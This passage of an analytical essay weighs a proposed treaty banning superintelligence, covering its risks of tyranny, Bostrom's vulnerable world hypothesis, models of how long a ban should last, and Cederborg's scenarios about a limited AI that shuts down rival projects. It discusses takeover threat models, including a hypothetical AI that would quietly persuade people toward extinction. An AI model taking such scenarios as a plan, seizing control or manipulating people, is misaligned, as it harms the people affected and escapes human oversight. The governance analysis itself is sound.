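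Closer cooperation between the two governments therefore makes the ban less likely to collapse, but it also leaves everyone else with less protection from them. The drafters expect that other powerful countries may join the council, which would help, although each new member could also veto urgent action. One remedy would be to let a small council tighten the rules but require a much larger majority of countries to loosen them. This is because stopping a training run quickly can save lives, while a decision to allow a superintelligence is not as urgent.

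### Whether the treaty would lead to less tyranny than a race

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as gathering AI chips in a few places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they claim that the current course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company builds an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it. Those people might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power and keep it permanently. The treaty would prevent superintelligence, which would leave time to decide who should control it.

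They give no calculation for this, and the comparison depends on how likely alignment is. A misaligned superintelligence wouldn't make anyone a dictator, because its owners would lose control too. If the chance of extinction without a treaty is above 90%, as MIRI's research leadership believes, then the chance that a few people rule the world with an obedient superintelligence is below 10%. On those figures, the reason to sign the treaty is survival, much more than liberty. The claim about tyranny is most persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed, since on that view the race probably ends with a few people controlling an obedient superintelligence.

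The treaty also leaves much of the danger in place. Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression, which could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Governments could do some of this with existing models, which the treaty lets them keep using. The treaty would even make those models easier for a government to control, because most of the chips that run them would be in facilities that officials had registered and could inspect.

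The drafters argue that such powers are compatible with freedom, noting that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The United States has remained a democracy, but the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. The public learned of the programme only because Edward Snowden leaked the evidence.

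The same powers would be more dangerous in a country without independent courts. China's government could accuse an inconvenient scientist of forbidden research, and the treaty would give it a respectable reason for keeping a list of scientists. Whistleblowers could seek asylum abroad, but a researcher's own government may supervise interviews with foreign inspectors. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with both leading governments, so a Chinese engineer who reported a violation would depend on that body to conceal the engineer's identity.

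Scher and colleagues suggest reducing these risks with controls shared between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. Narrow powers would help most if the law also restricted how officials use what they learn. A government given the chip register to prevent superintelligence could still use it to find out which newspaper or opposition party runs its own AI. The law could bar officials from using inspection records for any other purpose, and let a court throw out evidence obtained that way, without weakening the ban.

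The drafters do have a good case that the treaty is probably a smaller threat to freedom than an unregulated race that somebody wins with an aligned superintelligence, at least while the AI it permits is too weak to replace soldiers and officials. Inspectors, police officers and clerks would enforce the treaty, and a tyrant who took it over would still depend on them. People have overthrown many such regimes, or waited for the leader to die and the officials to lose faith. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not need any of these people.

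A third option is for governments to regulate AI companies strictly, require outside auditors and forbid anyone to put an army under the control of a single person's AI, without banning superintelligence. Someone who worries mainly about tyranny might prefer this because it would address the danger directly and create fewer new powers. Someone more worried about extinction would answer that the auditors don't know how to align a superintelligence either. That person could still want the treaty to include the rules on armies and auditors, since a government willing to give up superintelligence should find it easier to give up an army that cannot refuse an order.

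## Later technologies and the length of the ban

If a ban on superintelligence lasts fifty years, people will invent other technologies in that time, and some that the ban doesn't cover may be able to destroy civilisation. This risk depends on how dangerous those technologies are and how long the ban lasts, which in turn depends on who has the authority to end it and what they are waiting for.

### An urn full of inventions

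In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than any particular care.

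Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are difficult and expensive to make, but Leo Szilard couldn't have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that case, Szilard couldn't have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the students it expelled would have worked out why. Once people had begun to blow up cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed anyone who hid them, which Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario.

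Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Humanity could survive that, so his threshold is lower than the extinction that MIRI fears.

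Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation | Global governance |
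| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with states able to enforce the rules at home |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, provided that everyone is cautious |

The race to build AGI resembles one of Bostrom's examples. He imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have tested it anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom thinks this would be a type 2a vulnerability, because rivalry would push people into taking a risk they would all prefer to avoid. A ban on rival AGI projects tries to remove a danger of this kind, but it doesn't address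 any other technologies that could destroy civilization.

### Why Bostrom wants stronger government

One of the four ways Bostrom considers to protect a vulnerable world is to stop developing technology. He thinks this is unrealistic and, if it succeeded, would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. But he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. A ban on superintelligence is compatible with this advice.

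People could also try to reduce the number who want to cause destruction, but if a single person can destroy civilisation, cutting that number from a thousand to five hundred hardly helps. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5% or 10%.

The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. To stop them all, a state would have to notice when anyone began to prepare an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings, and officers can send a drone or a police unit if they see something suspicious. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, constant surveillance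 of the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

Surveillance wouldn't be enough for the second type, because governments might do the damage. Preventing that would take an institution that could make powerful states cooperate even when they had strong reasons not to. An AGI enforcer has some of this power, but only over AI, and knowing where every chip is wouldn't help its inspectors detect a new weapon that didn't need chips.

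Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. He also describes less drastic measures that would protect against some black balls. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, and laboratories would not have their own machines.

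### Antidotes, speed and the danger of the police

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom, argues that inventions can protect people from other inventions. Better vaccines, protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could defeat an engineered plague without surveillance of every laboratory. If every dangerous technology has at least one such antidote, the paper argues, people should develop many technologies at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time.

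Faster progress would also leave less time between a danger and the defence against it. Suppose a new weapon has a 2% chance of devastating civilisation each year until somebody invents a defence twenty years later. Civilisation would have about a 67% chance of escaping devastation, or about 82% if research went twice as fast. This counts against a ban on advanced AI, since AI might have sped up the research. If the ban halved the speed of research, the gap would grow to forty years and the chance of escape would fall to 45%. But the ban would also delay the invention of the weapon, and faster research would not help if somebody used the weapon as soon as it existed.

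The argument assumes that civilisation would be safe if people had invented everything there is to invent. Nobody knows whether that is true. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will always keep up, and they mention advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation that a superintelligence might make possible. If they are right, the ban would protect people from superintelligence and also from some of what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, because it would stop anyone from building the most productive inventor.

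The critic also doubts that governments can tell which research to restrict. A ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from using the method for nuclear power, while North Korea ignored the ban. Regulation could therefore slow useful applications more than dangerous ones.

A global surveillance state might itself be a catastrophe. The critic points out that in many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved their own people. At least 15% of the world's population might strongly resist a government as intrusive as the one Bostrom describes, and a government that killed everyone who resisted would cause enough deaths to meet his definition of devastation. Such a government could also suppress useful research for generations. This worry is serious for an enforcer with authority over every future invention, though it hardly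 applies to a few rules about DNA.

### What fifty years of other dangers could cost

A simple model helps show when a narrow mandate would be too narrow. Suppose an enforcer stops all rival AGI, and the dangers outside its mandate together have a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe each year. If *r* stays constant, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*.

| Yearly risk outside the mandate | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
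|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. Even the highest rate adds up to a risk of only about 2% over two years, so an enforcer could reasonably ignore everything except AGI. But over fifty years it adds up to 39%, almost four times the 10% risk from AI that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

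The extra risk from a narrow mandate is smaller than these totals, because a wider one wouldn't remove every other danger. If a wider mandate halved a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of avoiding those dangers for fifty years would rise from 78% to 88%. But the wider powers might also make tyranny more likely. An added 0.25% chance each year that the enforcer became a permanent dictatorship would cancel that large gain.

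The annual risk could also change over time. If other institutions halved a 1% risk every ten years, the chance of escaping for fifty years would rise from 61% to about 87%, without any new powers for the AGI enforcer. But if the risk began at only 0.1% and doubled every ten years, reaching 3% a year by the fiftieth year, the chance would be about 65%. Someone who believes Bostrom's hypothesis should expect the risk to rise unless governments change a great deal, so a low risk today wouldn't reassure them about a long ban.

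### How long it would be worth waiting

Dangers outside the mandate also affect how long the ban should last. An aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent plagues and wars. Postponing it leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer, but also gives them more time to make the superintelligence safe.

Suppose that every ten years of research halves the chance that launching a superintelligence would be catastrophic, and that a successful launch would end all the other dangers. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The table gives the length of ban that maximizes the chance of a good outcome.

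| Yearly risk outside the mandate | Launch risk at which waiting stops helping | Best length of ban if the launch risk starts at 10% | Best length if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 28 years | 60 years |
| 0.5% | 7% | 6 years | 37 years |
| 1% | 13% | No ban | 28 years |

People who share MIRI's pessimism should want a ban of several decades in every row. For someone who puts the initial risk at 10%, the best length ranges from 28 years to no ban, depending on the row. A ban is worth keeping for longer if people are safer while they wait, so supporters of a long ban have a selfish reason to want other institutions to deal with pandemics and nuclear war.

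The model leaves out many possibilities. Research might solve alignment suddenly, or not at all. A superintelligence that did what its owners wanted might not end the other dangers, especially if its owners were one of them. The model also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. People could recover from many plagues and wars, but not from extinction, so anyone who cares mainly about extinction should use a lower yearly rate and wait longer.

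### Who decides that the ban can end

MIRI doesn't want the ban to be permanent, and has said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Somebody will eventually have to decide that it is safe to go ahead, and the proposals differ on what they should look for.

| Exit condition | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alignment, after a pivotal act | The project that stopped its rivals learns how to align a more powerful AI | The project, or whoever has taken control of it |
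| Enhanced human intelligence | Much more capable people take over the work on alignment | Not stated |
| Draft treaty | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The United States and China, as the first members of the council |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |

Scientists would find it hard to reach the agreement the statement requires, because the ban would stop them from testing a superintelligence. They would have to judge from theory and weaker systems, and Yudkowsky thinks that what works on weaker systems may fail on a stronger one. Scientists are also far from agreement now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came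 to outperform humans at everything. A ban could specify how far that share must fall, but the statement contains no such number and names nobody to carry out the survey.

The treaty at least has a council that could make the decision, but its members might end the ban for reasons unrelated to alignment. The drafters foresee that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A government that believed its rival was cheating could choose to build it, even if its scientists had made no progress on alignment. That choice would become more tempting as better algorithms made the limits on training less effective.

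Scher and colleagues recommend preparing for a long halt because leaders could always shorten it. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that it wouldn't be long enough to solve alignment or to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. Their argument works only if leaders are willing to end the ban once the reasons for it are gone. Two governments used to controlling the world's AI chips might keep extending the ban to deal with further problems.

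### Waiting for cleverer people

MIRI has suggested that human enhancement could make it easier to judge when to end the ban. Regulators may struggle to tell when an AI is safe, but they can see whether a treatment makes people better at solving difficult problems, or whether a copied brain behaves like the original person. If enhanced people did the alignment research, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, they or someone they advised would also make the final decision about superintelligence. Others at MIRI vary in how hopeful they are about this plan.

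The ban might have to last a very long time. One reader of MIRI's announcement that it was turning to policy thought that selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations might produce much smarter people within a century or two, and that brain scanning was nowhere near good enough to upload anybody. If the ban had to last a hundred years, even a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes would leave only a 61% chance of surviving to the end of it. Another reader wanted research on uploading to begin before the ban did, because a fragile ban might not last long enough for people to build the field from nothing.

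Enhanced people might be dangerous. A third reader imagined a kind person who became superintelligent, lived millions of subjective years on a fast computer, and accidentally destroyed humanity in a physics experiment. Someone replied that such a person would also be much better at noticing risks. Slowly enhancing many people with different values could keep any one of them from getting too far ahead. But someone would have to choose the people and control the pace, and the first reader to raise the danger doubted that ordinary humans could control minds much smarter than their own.

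These objections don't rule out enhancement, but they show that it isn't enough on its own to end the ban. A government would still need to decide how clever and trustworthy the enhanced people must be before they may build a superintelligence. The enhanced people themselves might be best able to judge this, but they would have an interest in the answer.

### Cederborg's scenario

Thomas Cederborg, in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), argues that a project could feel forced to hurry even after it had no rivals left. He makes his assumptions very favourable to the project, so that nobody can blame the result on a technical failure:

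1. A group of people keeps improving a method of enhancing human intelligence. As a precaution, they use each new version on only a quarter of the group.
2. They build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work. It permanently removes the threat from all competing projects, keeps everyone in the group calm and sane, and guarantees that their next AI will have exactly the goals they choose.
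3. A majority vote can launch that next AI, a "Sovereign" that acts on its own initiative. A majority can also take away the vote of any member whose enhancement has gone wrong.
4. The group already has a popular proposal for the Sovereign's goals. Nobody has found a serious flaw in it, but they plan to study it for a long time and keep enhancing themselves.
5. The most recently enhanced members notice that the process has changed their values. The others don't know yet, but could find out at any time and take away their votes.
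6. If these members wait, they will probably lose all influence over the Sovereign's design. If they launch it now, they risk an undiscovered flaw in its goals, but they can still protect the things that only they care about.
7. They decide to take the risk and persuade the others to hurry. They are the cleverest people in the group, and they have a good argument, since the next round of enhancement really might produce somebody with strange values who hides them.
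8. The group votes for the popular proposal, and the Sovereign faithfully pursues goals that nobody has properly examined.

Cederborg argues that even people this clever could miss a flaw in the proposal, because choosing a goal well and building an AI that pursues it are different skills. Similarly, an engineer who can put someone on the moon may not be able to predict what the project will do to society. A small enhanced group might also be worse at finding flaws than the best of several billion ordinary people, particularly if its members are in a hurry.

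Cederborg gives a real example of a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, delegates representing everyone negotiate over what the AI should do. This gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, presumably because the other delegates would concede a lot to avoid being hurt. He thinks an AI that followed this plan could produce a world far worse than extinction. Yudkowsky added a description of the problem to Arbital in 2023.

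The full scenario is improbable, and Cederborg admits that every added detail makes it less likely. He uses it as a counterexample to the belief that people can safely postpone studying an AI's goals until they have stopped their rivals. He wants that research to start now and says no project is dedicated to it.

His shorter scenario needs no enhanced humans. An electorate controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a Sovereign. The majority agrees on its goals, but a minority with different values grows every year. If 70% of voters support the launch and that share falls by half a percentage point a year, supporters will lose their two-thirds majority in less than seven years. They therefore have a deadline even though no other project exists.

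Politicians already behave like this. After the American Federalists lost the election of 1800, they created new judgeships, and President John Adams filled them in his last weeks in office. The next Congress abolished the new courts in 1802, but nobody could count on being able to abolish a superintelligence.

The draft treaty could create similar pressure. If American leaders expected China to become much stronger within ten years, they might push for a joint superintelligence while they could still insist on equal control of it. One safeguard would be to require two votes, ten years apart. In the example of the shrinking majority, support would have fallen to 65% by the second vote and the launch would not go ahead. But the same rule would also delay a safe superintelligence by ten years, and a minority of just over a third could block it forever.

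### Whether a short delay counts as pivotal

Cederborg originally called his post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". John Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal, and that people should not let the term be watered down. Another reader, Martin Randall, replied with an example from Arbital, in which uploading fifty researchers counts as pivotal even though they may still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg's limited AI does much the same thing. An act can also qualify by drastically increasing the probability of success. Wentworth agreed with Randall's reply.

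Cederborg changed the title anyway because he had realised that "pivotal act" implies a good event, and he didn't want to claim that launching the limited AI was good. The launch would protect people from rival projects, but it would also make it easier for somebody to carry out a terrible plan.

He then described a case that he thought would satisfy everyone. A man called Dave launches an AI, with permission from the UN Security Council, just before another AI would have killed everybody. Dave's AI permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects, and a global electorate chooses the goals of the next AI, but has to do so quickly for political reasons. Almost all the candidates are excellent, but one would gently persuade people over a few dozen generations to have fewer children and shorter lives, until nobody was left. Dave has designed his AI not to discuss the choice, in case it interferes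 by accident. The launch was surely pivotal because it saved humanity, but people still have very little time to find out which candidate would lead to extinction.

Randall has the better reading of Arbital's definition. Wentworth's stricter reading is also less practical, because nobody could tell whether an act was pivotal until they saw what people did afterwards. Another participant similarly said that it may be impossible to know in advance. Under either definition, a plan to stop every rival project has to estimate how long the winners will be able to wait.

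### What people would do with the time

Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that people living under a ban will be better placed to deal with later dangers than anyone is today. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". If governments had agreed that year on a list of inventions to prohibit, they would probably have left out the atomic bomb. An enforcer that tried to list every dangerous technology now would make similar mistakes, and might enforce the flawed list for decades.

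Soares shares MIRI's fear of hastily locking in the future, and says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent. He wants whoever stops the rival projects to hand the larger decisions to a process that lets people keep learning. He is fairly optimistic that they could find a good process, because scientists have often solved hard problems when they had time and no disaster was imminent. He also thinks people careful enough to solve alignment would probably be careful about choosing it.

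Critics can accept all of this and still object that the mandate doesn't require anyone to use the time well. The enforcer has done its job if no rival builds AGI, even if nobody improves vaccines, studies what goals a superintelligence should have, or prepares for the end of the ban. Soares's reason for trusting the people who solve alignment also doesn't apply to a treaty, which politicians could sign and enforce without solving alignment.

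*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, lists several open questions about what happens after the immediate danger has passed. They include how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction, how it could avoid a permanent dictatorship, and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep it stable. Proponents of a narrow mandate claim to have answered the last question.

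When governments sign the ban, they could make other institutions responsible for these jobs and for making the ban unnecessary, leaving the enforcer with only one prohibition to uphold. Bostrom recommends using relatively peaceful times to build better ways of settling international disputes. The treaty's members could pay for that work, along with vaccine research and Cederborg's proposed research on AI goals, and report on their progress at the conference that the draft already requires every three years.
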